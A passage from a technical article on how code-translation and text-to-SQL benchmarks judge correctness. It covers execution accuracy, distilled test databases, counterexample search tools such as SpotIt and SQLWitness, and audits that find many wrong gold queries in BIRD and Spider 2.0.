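Intel's tool produced translations that passed every test for 73 of the 80 projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and for 63 with GPT-5.4. When the tool could use test results to correct its work, the totals rose to 75 and 70, but these totals have the same weakness as the CRUST-Bench scores after test feedback.

Writing such tests by hand is slow, so Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write them for 68 of the C libraries. The tests could call only a library's public functions and had to avoid undefined behaviour, which rules out many of the impossible inputs that fuzzers produce. On average, the tests for a library ran 88% of its branches and cost $13.20 to write. They worked as well as the experts' tests when used as feedback for translation.

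Intel also used its tool without tests to translate a command-line program built on the Git library libgit2, about 112,000 lines of C, into safe Rust. The translation compiled and its basic help command worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed at once. One cause was that the program compared two memory addresses instead of the data stored there. A developer working with an AI agent got the command working in about eight hours.

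TRACTOR is also funding work on proofs. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a tool under development that will check equivalence for concurrent C code, in which several parts of a program run at the same time. Ordinary tests are especially weak for such code because a fault may appear only when the parts run in a particular order. The programme also aims to produce Rust of the quality and style that a skilled developer would write, which neither tests nor proofs of equivalence can measure.

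## Text-to-SQL on one database or many: Spider

In code translation, running the source program gives the expected results. A text-to-SQL system starts from a question in ordinary language and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from tables. The question can't be run, so someone has to write a correct query first to get the expected results. Suppose a small library keeps one table of members and one of loans.

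| members: id | name | city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | Leeds |
| 2 | Ben | York |
| 3 | Cleo | York |
| 4 | Dev | Hull |

| loans: member_id | title | days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emma | 35 |
| 2 | Dracula | 40 |

A librarian wants to know which cities have members who kept a book for more than 30 days. A benchmark would pair this question with a gold query, the reference query that counts as correct:

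```sql
SELECT DISTINCT m.city
FROM members AS m JOIN loans AS l ON m.id = l.member_id
WHERE l.days > 30
```

The second line matches each loan to its borrower, the third keeps the long loans, and `DISTINCT` removes repeated cities. The result is Leeds and York. A model might generate this query instead:

```sql
SELECT m.city
FROM members AS m JOIN loans AS l ON m.id = l.member_id
```

This query ignores the length of the loan and does not remove duplicate cities. It still returns Leeds and York, because both loans lasted more than 30 days and the two borrowers live in different cities.

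### Comparing the queries themselves

*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark of 10,181 questions and 5,693 different queries on 200 databases. Eleven students wrote and reviewed it in about 1,000 hours. The test databases do not appear in the training data, so a system cannot succeed by memorising queries for a familiar database. The best system at the time scored 12.4%.

That score uses exact match, Spider's first metric, which does not run the queries. It splits the generated query and the gold query into clauses and compares the contents of each clause as a set, so two queries can list the same columns or conditions in a different order and still match. But if the gold query finds the latest date by sorting the dates and taking the first, a query that uses `MAX` fails, even though it finds the same date.

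The students were told to use the same pattern whenever several equivalent queries were possible. This made the data easier to learn from, but it also meant that systems scored higher on exact match if they copied the students' style. Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024), in *ETM*, compared later systems on both kinds of metric. C3, which prompts ChatGPT without any examples from Spider, returned the right results on 79.5% of questions but scored 43.9% on exact match. A system trained on Spider's queries returned the right results on 78.4% of questions and scored 70.9% on exact match.

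Exact match also accepts some incorrect queries. It does not check values, so it treats `days > 30` and `days > 99` as the same condition. The official script also ignored the conditions that link tables in a `JOIN` because of a bug.

### Execution accuracy and the missing row

Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which the generated query returns the same result as the gold query on the test database. Yu, Zhang and colleagues defined it in 2018 but did not report it at first, and they warned that an incorrect query could return the right result by chance.

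The library query above is a false acceptance of this kind. It has two faults, and each needs a different new loan to expose it:

| Loan added to the database | Gold query returns | Generated query returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leeds, York | Leeds, York |
| Cleo, 50 days | Leeds, York | Leeds, York, York |
| Dev, 10 days | Leeds, York | Leeds, York, Hull |

*The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports that a query missing a required `DISTINCT` passed because the benchmark's database contained no duplicate values.

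Empty results are another source of false acceptances. Habibollah and Rafiei (2026) found in *SynSQL* that the gold query returns no rows for about 7% of Spider's development questions. For example, one question asks for stadiums with a capacity between 5,000 and 10,000, and the database has none. Any query that also returns no rows passes, even if it answers a different question.

### When a useful answer fails

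Suppose the librarian asks who kept which book for more than 30 days. If the gold query returns names and then titles, a strict comparison rejects a query that returns titles and then names, even though it gives the same information. It also rejects a result with an extra column. Someone who asks for the oldest person may be glad to see the person's age as well, but that result doesn't match a gold query that returns only the name.

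Some questions don't specify which columns to return. In *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out that a valid list of customers could contain their ID numbers, their names or both. Their software can accept several gold queries for one question and offers a looser comparison that allows missing or extra columns. Under the looser comparison, however, a query that returns every column could pass without identifying the one the user wanted. In *Taming SQL Complexity*, Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that in business software it can be worse to reject a useful query than to accept one with a minor flaw. A benchmark has less reason to be lenient, however, when its purpose is to rank systems.

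An evaluator also has to decide whether repeated rows and row order count. There are three common rules:

- As sets, two results match if they contain the same rows, however often each occurs.
- As multisets, they match only if each row also occurs the same number of times.
- As ordered lists, they match only if the rows are also in the same order.

With Cleo's loan added, the gold query returns Leeds and York while the generated one returns Leeds, York and York. These results are equal as sets but not as multisets. BIRD, a later benchmark with larger databases, compares results as sets, according to *ReToolSQL* (2026). Under that rule, no test data can reveal a missing `DISTINCT` in the library query. Set comparison also passes a query that sorts its rows in the wrong order.

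Comparing query results as ordered lists catches wrong sorting, but it can reject correct results when the question does not ask for an order. Even when the question does, two loans of equal length can correctly appear in either order. It is therefore sensible to compare results as lists only when order matters and as multisets otherwise.

### Distilling a set of databases

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, replaced the single test database with a small set chosen to expose mistakes. They built it in three steps:

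1. They made mutants of each gold query by changing one number, text value, comparison or column name, or by deleting one part. For the library query, the mutants would include `days > 31`, `days >= 30` and a version without the `WHERE` line. Two changes at once could cancel out, since `days >= 31` means the same as `days > 30` for whole numbers. The average query had 94 mutants.
2. They generated 1,000 random databases for each set of tables. Links between tables had to be valid, so that every loan would belong to an existing member. The script mixed random values with the constants in the gold query and close variants of them. This matters because only a loan of exactly 30 days separates `days > 30` from `days >= 30`, and a random 64-bit number is almost never 30.
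3. They went through the databases and kept one only if it separated the gold query from a mutant that none of the databases already kept could separate.

Let g(w) be the result of the gold query g on database w. The aim is to find the smallest set of databases S such that

for every mutant q, some w in S has q(w) ≠ g(w)

The third step left an average of 42 databases per query, though it does not guarantee the smallest possible set. The whole procedure took about a week on 16 processors. Running all the gold queries on the final set takes 75 minutes, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

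The original databases failed to expose 5% of the mutants, and the distilled set failed to expose less than 1%. Most of these undetected mutants are equivalent to the gold query. For example, `COUNT(*) > 1` and `COUNT(*) != 1` select the same groups because every group has at least one row. A few aren't equivalent but still go undetected. For example, a query for dogs younger than the average age and a query for dogs no older than the average return different results only if the database contains a dog of exactly average age, which random generation rarely produces.

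Test suite accuracy is the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as the gold query on every database in the set. Any query equivalent to the gold query passes, so the metric may overestimate the share of equivalent queries but cannot underestimate it.

### How often the older metrics were wrong

Zhong and colleagues applied the new metric to 21 systems from Spider's leaderboard and used its verdicts to measure the errors of the older ones. They fixed the mistake with `JOIN` conditions first. The figures are shares of all generated queries:

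| Metric | False acceptances: average / worst system | False rejections: average / worst system |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.5% / 2.0% | 2.6% / 8.1% |
| Execution on the original database | 6.5% / 9.0% | None, if equivalence to the gold query is the standard |

On the hardest questions, execution on the original database falsely accepted 11.0% of queries on average and 17.6% for the worst system. These percentages understate how often incorrect queries passed, because the total includes correct queries. If a system is right 60% of the time and 6.5% of its queries are false acceptances, about one in six of its incorrect queries passes.

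To check the new metric, the researchers examined 100 queries that passed it but failed exact match. All 100 were equivalent to their gold queries.

Execution on a single database still ranked the systems well, because it had inflated all their scores by similar amounts. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, with 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.98 between execution on the original database and test suite accuracy, although it fell to 0.82 on the hardest questions. Spider's official script, with its mistake, reached only 0.40 against test suite accuracy. Test suite accuracy became the official metric in November 2020, according to Spider's code repository.

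The inflation varied more among later systems. Ascoli and colleagues found that execution on one database falsely accepted 10% to 12% of the queries from three systems trained on Spider, but 15% to 23% of those from four systems built around prompted language models. Their strict standard counts a query as wrong if it relies on something the database's rules do not guarantee, such as a column having no missing values. Some queries that fail this standard would work on any data the owner is likely to store. But the unequal rates mean execution accuracy favoured the prompted systems.

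### Mistakes that the mutants do not resemble

Mutants of the gold query ensure that the databases test every part of that query, but they don't cover anything that only the generated query contains. Zhong and colleagues found one example among about 200,000 generated queries for WikiSQL, an earlier benchmark with simpler questions. The gold query asked for the largest value in a column, and the generated one added a condition that the value must exceed 10. No database in the set had a largest value of 10 or less, so the generated query passed. Zhong and colleagues warned that such mistakes might become more common once developers optimised their systems for the new metric.

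Some queries with ordinary mistakes also differ from the gold query by more than one small change. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question that asks for the football players with the highest rating. The gold query returns every player with that rating, while the generated query sorts the players and keeps only the first. Their results differ only if players tie for the highest rating, and the older method produced a database without a tie.

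ParSEval builds databases that make each operation in a query behave in different ways. For example, some rows pass a filter and others fail, or some rows have a match in a join and others do not. Chen and colleagues labelled 1,534 pairs of gold and generated queries from BIRD by hand and found 979 that were not equivalent. ParSEval detected 91.0% of these, compared with 76.3% for the method of Zhong and colleagues. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which had six minutes per pair and often ran out of time, whereas its original set of databases took a week to build. SpotIt, a later tool, searches directly for a database on which a given generated query and the gold query return different results.

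### SynSQL: databases written by language models

Randomly generated databases can contain impossible facts. In a table of basketball results, a script that fills in values at random might record a win for the team with the lower score. A query that compares the scores would then return a different result from a gold query that reads the recorded winner, although both are correct on real games.

SynSQL reduces this problem by having a language model generate plausible data for each question. The model receives the question and the database structure, but not the gold query. It first selects the relevant tables and columns, then fills them with rows that include difficult cases. A critic, also a language model, scores the data from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as variety and valid links between tables. If the average score is below 8, the critic describes the faults and the model tries again,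 up to three times. For one question about racetracks, this produced two tables of 20 kilobytes in place of a 22-megabyte database, so a person could check all the data by eye.

A generated query counts as correct only if it matches the gold query on both the original database and the new one. All the systems lost points under this rule:

| Benchmark | Systems tested | Original scores | Drop in points |
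|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 4 | 77.5% to 80.7% | 2.4 to 6.1 |
| BIRD | 5 | 66.8% to 72.1% | 5.5 to 9.1 |
| Spider 2.0, SQLite part | 2 | 12.6% and 40.0% | 3.0 to 14.1 |

The ranges include results with data written by different language models. The largest drop was for GPT 5.4 on Spider 2.0, a benchmark with more complex business databases. On Spider, C3 went from a quarter of a point ahead of Graphix, a trained system, to two to three points behind. This fits with Ascoli and colleagues' finding that C3 had the highest false acceptance rate of all.

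As with the stronger repair tests, the drops alone do not show that the new databases are good. About 99% of the databases were valid in the sense that they respected the rules of the original tables, and any disagreement on a valid database proves that two queries are not equivalent. But on about 18% of BIRD questions, even with the best of the three models, the gold query returned nothing on the new data. In one case it looked for the value `OWNER`, while the model had written `owner`. A query that ignored case would have found the row and been marked wrong, although it answered the question.

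Habibollah and Rafiei examined 84 of these empty results. In 40 cases the model had left out a table or column that the gold query used. In the other 44 the values did not match, and 17 of those mismatches were due to unclear or inconsistent questions and gold queries in BIRD.

### Stronger databases and wrong gold queries

The distilled databases use mutants to find gaps in the tests, as SWE-ABS does in program repair, but two parts of the process are easier in SQL. First, the gold query computes the expected result on any new database, so nobody has to write it, and the test cannot depend on a program's internal structure, as some of the new repair tests did. Second, equivalent mutants are harmless because they return the same result as the gold query on every database and so never lead to a new test. SWE-ABS has to rely on language models to recognise them. SynSQL uses no mutants and is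 closer to the first step of SWE-ABS, in which a model drafts tests for unusual cases.

All these methods assume that the gold query is right. Even SynSQL, which creates new data from the question, takes the expected result from the gold query, so a mistake in that query does the same harm as a mistake in a reference patch. Suppose the library's gold query mistakenly used `days >= 30`. On the original database, a correct query with `days > 30` would pass, because no loan lasted exactly 30 days. The distilling method is designed to add such a loan, which would make the correct query fail.

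Spider contains wrong gold queries. Zhong and colleagues found one that selects cities with a population `BETWEEN 160000 AND 90000`, which no number can satisfy because the limits are in the wrong order. In June 2020 the benchmark's maintainers updated about 4% of the development examples to correct errors and mismatched labels. The SALUS audit found a much larger problem in BIRD.

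## Searching for a database that separates two queries: BIRD and SpotIt

*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD because real data is larger and less tidy than Spider's. BIRD's databases have about 549,000 rows on average, compared with about 2,000 in Spider's. The benchmark has 12,751 questions with gold queries, on 95 databases from fields such as finance, sport and health care. One question asks for an average salary, but the database stores salaries as text with currency signs and commas, so a query has to convert them to numbers first.

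Many questions depend on facts that a system could not guess from the names of the tables and columns. BIRD supplies these facts as written hints. One hint is that only accounts of type "OWNER" are eligible for loans. Others contain formulas, definitions of specialist terms or the meanings of codes, such as "C" for a basketball centre. GPT-4 scored 34.9% on the hidden test set without hints and 54.9% with them. Data engineers and database students scored 72.4% without hints and 93.0% with them. The hints are therefore part of the task's specification, and a mistake in one can lead to a wrong gold query.

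Two annotators independently wrote a query for each question. If both queries returned the same result, experts chose one as the gold query. Otherwise, the annotators and experts discussed the question until they agreed. Li, Hui and colleagues argued that two skilled people would rarely produce the same wrong result on a large database.

However, this check has the same weakness as execution accuracy, because it compares two queries on a single database. *SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) discusses a BIRD question about districts where the average income is above $8,000 but no more than $9,000. The gold query uses the condition `BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000`, which wrongly includes 8,000. The lowest average in the database is 8,110, so a second annotator who wrote the correct condition would have got the same result.

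BIRD's main score is execution accuracy, which compares the results of the generated and gold queries as sets. Under a second score, which also rewards speed, a query that returns the right result gets √(T_gold / T_generated), where T is the running time, and a wrong one gets 0. A correct query that runs four times as fast as the gold query therefore gets 2.

### How SpotIt searches

A larger database does not necessarily contain the one row that would expose a mistake. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, therefore search for a counterexample database, one on which the generated query and the gold query return different results. Their tool, SpotIt, starts with tables of at most one row and works up to a limit of K rows per table:

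1. It sets up the tables with an unknown in place of every value. It adds the rules of the original database, for example that every account must belong to an existing district.
2. It translates both queries into conditions that link the unknowns to the queries' results, and adds the condition that the two results differ.
3. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, tries to fill in the unknowns. If it proves that no values work, SpotIt allows one more row per table and tries again, until it reaches K.
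4. If the solver finds values, SpotIt puts them in a real database and runs both queries on it with the database engine SQLite. The generated query fails only if the results really differ.

The paper illustrates the search with two queries on a table R:

```sql
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2
```

Let K be 1, and let x be the unknown `id` in the table's only row. Let r₁ be true if the first query returns that row, and r₂ if the second does. Slightly simplified, the solver receives three conditions:

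r₁ is true exactly if x > 1

r₂ is true exactly if x > 2

r₁ ≠ r₂

Neither query returns the row if x is 1 or less, and both return it if x is 3 or more. The only whole number that satisfies all three conditions is 2, so the counterexample is a table with a single row whose `id` is 2. The first query returns 2 and the second returns nothing.

If the second query had the condition `id >= 2`, no whole number would separate the queries. The solver would then have proved that they agree on every table with at most one row. Testing could establish this only by trying every possible `id`.

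This is called bounded equivalence. Two queries Q₁ and Q₂ are equivalent up to K rows if

Q₁(D) = Q₂(D) for every valid database D whose tables each have at most K rows

Some differences between queries appear only with more rows. For instance, the two queries for top-rated football players in the earlier ParSEval example differ only if players tie, so they agree on any table with one player.

SpotIt's search engine extends *VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which proved or disproved bounded equivalence for more than 70% of 24,455 pairs of queries. VeriEQL represented a date as a single whole number, which is enough to compare two dates but not to extract the year. Klopfenstein and colleagues represent a date as a year, a month and a day, with conditions that allow 29 February only in leap years. They also added operations on text. These changes raised the share of query pairs that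 the engine could analyse from 84–87% to 94–97%, depending on the text-to-SQL system.

### Ten systems under a stricter check

Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained the queries that ten leading systems generated for 1,533 questions from BIRD's public development set. They ran SpotIt with K = 5 on every query that had passed the official test. They also tried a version with cross-checking, which uses each counterexample found for one system to test the other systems' queries for the same question.

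| System | Official test | SpotIt | With cross-checking | Rank on each, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-32B | 71.32% | 58.80% | 57.82% | 1, 3, 4 |
| GENA-2 | 70.53% | 59.84% | 59.13% | 2, 1, 1 |
| ALPHA | 69.36% | 55.87% | 55.02% | 3, 6, 6 |
| GENA-1 | 69.23% | 59.45% | 59.00% | 4, 2, 2 |
| CSC-7B | 69.17% | 58.54% | 57.95% | 5, 4, 3 |
| RSL | 67.67% | 56.58% | 55.80% | 6, 5, 5 |

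The other four systems kept their ranks. Across all ten, scores dropped by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, or by 10.2 to 14.3 with cross-checking. For CSC-32B, the drop with cross-checking was 207 queries, about 19% of those that had passed. SWE-ABS rejected a similar share of passing patches in program repair.

The changes in rank make the differences between the leading systems look larger than they are, because their scores were close. CSC-32B originally led GENA-2 by about 12 questions, and with cross-checking it finished only two questions behind CSC-7B. ALPHA's fall from third to sixth is better evidence that the official test favours some systems, because ALPHA lost four points more than GENA-1, which had started level with it.

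When SpotIt found a counterexample, the search took less than four seconds on average for every system. SQLite confirmed between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples. The rest were false alarms, in which the solver's model of SQL did not match the real engine's behaviour. Without the SQLite check, SpotIt would have failed some queries because of these false alarms.

A query kept its pass if SpotIt could not analyse it or ran out of time. The new scores can therefore overstate how often a system's query is equivalent to the gold query, though they may understate how often it answers the question correctly.

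### Which query was wrong

A counterexample proves that two queries differ but doesn't show which one is wrong. Because SpotIt tries small tables first, its counterexamples have only a few rows, and a person can usually see what causes the difference. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 randomly sampled counterexamples for CSC-32B. The gold query was wrong in most of them, the generated query was wrong in only 26%, and the question was ambiguous in another 10%.

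One incorrect generated query looked for a student called Katy without checking that she studied the required subject, but still passed the official test. An ambiguous question asked for the "members" of a club who study environmental engineering. The gold query counted only people whose recorded position is "Member", which leaves out the club's secretary.

The mistakes in the gold queries were often basic. A question about the first paying customer on a certain day had a gold query that sorted the times from latest to earliest. Another asked for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, where the codes `-` and `+-` both mean normal. The gold query had this condition:

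```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The annotator presumably meant to exclude both codes. In SQL, however, `'+-'` is a separate condition, which SQLite treats as false, so the query excludes only `-`. All ten systems generated queries that differ from this one. On BIRD's database, the gold query and the generated query shown in the paper return the same date of birth.

In one case the mistake came from the hint. The question was about female patients with normal uric acid, which the hint defined as above 6.5 instead of at most 6.5. The gold query followed the hint, so SpotIt marked the generated query wrong even though it used the medically correct range.

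On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but differed from the gold query. The researchers found a faulty gold query in 31 of these, an ambiguous question in three and real errors by the systems in only two. When all ten systems disagree with the gold query, the gold query is probably wrong. Several of the systems use related language models and so may make the same mistakes, but shared mistakes explain very few of these cases.

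The same may be true of some queries that fail the official test. CSC-32B failed 294 questions that at least eight of the other nine systems also failed. These questions make up 19% of the development set. If most of them have faulty gold queries, even a perfect system could not score much above 80%. Klopfenstein and colleagues did not inspect these questions, and some may simply be hard.

### How a stricter check can punish a correct system

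The question about district incomes is a real example of the problem with the library's mistaken `days >= 30`. A correct query passes the official test because no district in the database has an average of exactly 8,000. When SpotIt creates such a district, the correct query fails.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and 20 of the gold queries contain a mistake that doesn't change the result on the official database. System A answers every question correctly. System B answers 85 correctly and makes the same mistake as the gold query on the other 15, perhaps because its developers trained it on queries by the same annotators. Both score 100% on the official test. A tool that detected every difference from the gold queries would give A 80% and B 95%.

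A stricter comparison therefore accepts fewer wrong queries when the gold query is right, but rejects more correct queries when the gold query is wrong. On BIRD, the second effect may well be larger. If the sample of 50 is representative, about 54 of CSC-32B's 207 newly rejected queries are wrong. Rejecting only those would lower its score by about 3.5 points instead of 13.5. Because the sample is small, the true drop could plausibly be between about 2 and 5 points.

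Correcting the references can raise models' scores. According to BIRD's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, in September 2023 the maintainers fixed all the errors they had found in the development set. GPT-4's score then rose from 46.35% to 49.15%, and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%.

### Are the invented databases realistic?

A constraint solver has no information about what a district or an account type is, so it can choose unrealistic values for them. In SpotIt's counterexample for the income question, one account has the type "2147483648". A developer could reasonably object to failing a query because of data that would never exist.

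SpotIt+, an extended version of the tool, learns what real data looks like from the benchmark's own databases. Tremante and colleagues extract five kinds of constraint:

- a number lies within a certain range
- a column contains only values from a fixed list
- a column has no missing values
- one column determines another, as a country's code determines its name
- one number in a row is never larger than another

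Such rules can be too strict if applied without review. The district incomes in BIRD's database run from 8,110 to 12,541, so a rule limiting incomes to that range would exclude the crucial value of 8,000. A language model therefore reviews each rule, removes those that seem accidental and widens ranges that seem too narrow. It kept 1,916 of 6,264 candidate rules. With these rules, the counterexample for the income question has a district in Prague and accounts of type "DISPONENT", both of which occur in the real data.

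When Tremante and colleagues reran the ten systems, scores dropped by 8.7 to 12.5 points without the new rules and by 6.1 to 8.8 points with them. The objection thus accounts for a quarter to a third of the original drop, depending on the system. With the rules, CSC-32B scored 63.43%, only two questions behind GENA-2 in first place, so most of its fall in the rankings depended on data that the rules exclude.

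One excluded counterexample concerned the average speed of a football team's build-up play. The generated query used SQL's `AVG` function, which ignores missing values, while the gold query divided the total by the number of rows. The results differ only if a speed is missing, and BIRD's data has no missing speeds.

Whether a database should allow missing values depends on how people will use it. Chen and colleagues describe two queries that count the schools in a county, one by counting names and the other by counting identification codes. The results differ if a school has no recorded name. The latest version of their tool, ParSEval, lets users decide whether names can be missing and whether repeated rows matter. This is more informative than a single verdict, because a database's owner may know that every school has a name when a benchmark's creator would have to guess.

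Realistic data does nothing about wrong gold queries. An average income of exactly $8,000 is entirely plausible, so SpotIt+ still fails the correct query.

### SQL that the search cannot handle

SpotIt can analyse a query only if somebody has encoded each of its operations for the solver. The main gap is window functions, which calculate a value for each row from a group of related rows, such as a superhero's rank by height. SpotIt also cannot handle recursive queries, which build a result by repeatedly applying a query to its own output.

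These gaps matter little on BIRD but a great deal on harder benchmarks. On the 135 Spider 2.0 questions that use SQLite, GPT-5 passed the official test on 57 and the system OmniSQL on 46. SpotIt could analyse only about half of GPT-5's passing queries and 61% of OmniSQL's. Window functions appeared in just over half of the unsupported cases. Counting the differences SpotIt found as failures lowered GPT-5's score from 42.2% to 36.3% and OmniSQL's from 34.1% to 22.2%. For OmniSQL, SpotIt found a difference in 16 of the roughly 28 queries it could analyse, a much higher proportion than the drop in score suggests.

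The limit of K rows is a smaller problem in practice. Raising K from 1 to 2 exposed many more differences in CSC-32B's queries, and going beyond 3 added few. But some differences need more rows. If one query on a single table keeps groups with more than ten rows and another keeps groups with at least ten, they differ only when a group has exactly ten rows, so a search with K = 5 would find them equivalent.

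Even within K rows, the guarantee depends on how accurately the tool models SQL. An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, found that VeriEQL wrongly treated these two conditions as equivalent:

```sql
WHERE name = 'a'
WHERE name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'
```

A single row with another name and `b` in the column `name2` separates the two queries. SpotIt models text in more detail than VeriEQL, so it may not make this mistake. But SpotIt's check, which runs counterexamples on a real engine, catches only false alarms. It can't detect when the solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, because there is then nothing to run.

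Ties cause the opposite error, a false alarm. If a query sorts its rows and keeps the first, SQL does not specify which of two tied rows comes first. An and Rigger attribute 54% of VeriEQL's false alarms to this.

### Combining a solver with real execution

A tool can handle more SQL if it runs the queries on a database engine instead of modelling their meaning itself. ParSEval does this in part, using a solver only to create test data and then running both queries on that data. It can therefore never prove two queries equivalent, but Chen and colleagues report that it supports up to 40% more query pairs than tools that attempt a proof. Proofs can also be slow. In one example, several proof tools failed to show within six minutes that a query for players whom nobody outranks is equivalent to a query for players whose rating equals the maximum.

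An and Rigger's own tool, SQLWitness, fills small tables at random instead of using a solver. It draws from a short list containing two arbitrary values, a missing value, any constants in the queries, and the neighbours of each numeric constant. For a condition such as `age >= 20`, the list includes 19, 20 and 21. SQLWitness stops after 19 databases in a row produce no new outcome for any condition it tracks.

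In tests on 26,665 query pairs, An and Rigger found that SQLWitness took 0.12 seconds per pair on average and detected more differences than VeriEQL, SpotIt or ParSEval on all six benchmarks. They allowed only two rows per table for the solver-based tools that require a row limit and stopped every tool after 60 seconds, so SpotIt could search much less than in its developers' experiment. SQLWitness works with the SQL of any database engine, whereas VeriEQL and SpotIt failed to process at least 95% of the pairs written for Microsoft's SQL Server.

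SQLWitness still missed 8.6% of the differences that VeriEQL or ParSEval found on BIRD. Some needed an exact combination of values across several rows, which random choice seldom produces. Others needed a value that was not on SQLWitness's list. For example, sorting places by longitude and sorting them by its absolute value give different orders only if some longitudes are negative, and the list had no negative numbers. A solver can infer that the database needs a negative longitude. An evaluator can therefore run SQLWitness first and use a solver only for the pairs it fails to separate.

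## When the reference query is wrong: the audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

A search for counterexamples reveals a faulty gold query only when a generated query disagrees with it, as in most of the SpotIt cases that researchers checked by hand. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) directly audited the gold queries, questions and hints in part of BIRD and part of Spider 2.0, a newer benchmark closer to the work of a company's data analysts.

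XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* describes 632 problems drawn from real business applications, whose databases often have more than 1,000 columns. A solution may need several queries and over 100 lines of SQL. GPT-4o solved 86.6% of the original Spider's questions but only 10.1% of these. Spider 2.0-Snow is a version with 547 questions and all its data on Snowflake, a cloud database service. Its maintainers have published the expected answers to all 547 questions but the reference queries for only 121, so the audit covered those.

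### How the audit worked

From BIRD, Jin and colleagues took Mini-Dev, a selection of 500 development questions, two of them duplicates. The audit had three stages:

1. An AI reviewer based on OpenAI's model o3 ran small queries on the database, each checking one aspect of the gold query, and wrote a report on any fault it found.
2. Two of the researchers independently checked every reported fault. If they disagreed, all four discussed it and decided.
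3. The researchers looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added the errors that the firm Arcwise had found in an earlier audit.

Jin and colleagues give an example in which the reviewer checks a question about trading cards: what percentage of the cards without a power value are in French? The reviewer counted 31,053 cards without a power value, of which 14,892 had a French translation, so the answer is 48%. The gold query gives 13% because it joins each card to all its translations and counts the card once per language.

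In BIRD, the AI reviewer flagged 274 examples, and the researchers confirmed errors in 228 of them. Arcwise had found 23 more, and the third stage added 12. In total, 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) had errors. In Spider 2.0-Snow, 76 of 121 (62.8%) had errors, although XLANG Lab had corrected 45% of the examples in a first round of checking and 5% in a second.

### Four kinds of error

| Error | BIRD Mini-Dev, 263 faulty examples | Spider 2.0-Snow, 76 faulty examples |
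|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | 77 | 37 |
| The query does not fit the data | 152 | 44 |
| The query or hint relies on wrong domain knowledge | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |

Some examples contain several kinds of error, so the columns add up to more than the totals.

The first kind includes simple slips. One Spider 2.0 question asks for the weather within 5 kilometres of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake's function `ST_POINT` takes the longitude first, but the gold query gives the latitude first, so it looks up the weather in north-western Ukraine. A system that orders the coordinates correctly gets a different result.

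Errors of the second kind are harder to see because the query looks right until one examines the data. In BIRD's database of California schools, some rows describe whole school districts. The column `rtype` distinguishes schools from districts, but the annotators had marked it "unuseful" in the table description. At least five gold queries about schools omit it and so can return districts.

In one example of wrong domain knowledge, a question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, and its hint defines this range as "K-12". The gold query therefore sorts the schools by K-12 enrolment. But the K stands for kindergarten, so a school with a large kindergarten could come first without having the most pupils in grades 1 to 12.

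An ambiguous question can make a benchmark reject every reasonable answer. Seven Spider 2.0 gold queries delete quotation marks from their results, although the questions do not include this step. A system that leaves the quotation marks in fails, much as a correct patch can fail a repair test that requires a function name missing from the task description.

### How many gold queries are wrong?

In BIRD, 52.8% of examples have some fault, but far fewer have a wrong gold query. Jin and colleagues released two corrected versions of Mini-Dev, and *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts the changes. The full version has 132 new gold queries (26.5%), 88 revised questions and 97 revised hints. The other version keeps the original questions and hints and changes only 80 gold queries (16.1%).

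The difference arises because some queries correctly follow a hint that is itself wrong. The K-12 query, for example, is correct if the hint is treated as part of the task, but not if the user wants to know about real schools. Even when the hints are accepted as given, about one gold query in six is wrong.

Estimates from other audits of BIRD vary widely. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports 412 corrections from a 15-day check of the whole development set. In *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found almost twice as many errors in the same set, as well as errors in 810 of 2,147 test examples from the original Spider.

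| Audit | Part of BIRD | Examples with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Arcwise | Mini-Dev | 161 of 498 (32%) |
| Jin and colleagues | Mini-Dev | 263 of 498 (53%) |
| *MCI-SQL* | Development set | 412 of 1,534 (27%) |
| SALUS | Development set | 37% (estimate) |
| Yang and colleagues | Development set | 768 of 1,534 (50%) |

Yang and colleagues' tool, SQLDriller, works without assuming that the gold query is correct. It asks a language model for ten different candidate queries and uses an equivalence checker to build tiny databases on which the candidates return different results. A language model then reads each database and answers the original question directly, without SQL. SQLDriller proposes the candidate whose results match these answers most often. The direct answers were right 91.0% of the time on Spider and 83.2% on BIRD, and the model does not necessarily make the same mistakes as the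 annotators.

Four senior students then reviewed every example, spending about three minutes on each one in BIRD. Many of their corrections concerned whether to include items with a count of zero. For example, a Spider question asks for the name of each aircraft and how many flights it completes. The gold query omits aircraft with no flights, while the students' version lists them with a zero. The students' reading is more literal, but some users would accept either list.

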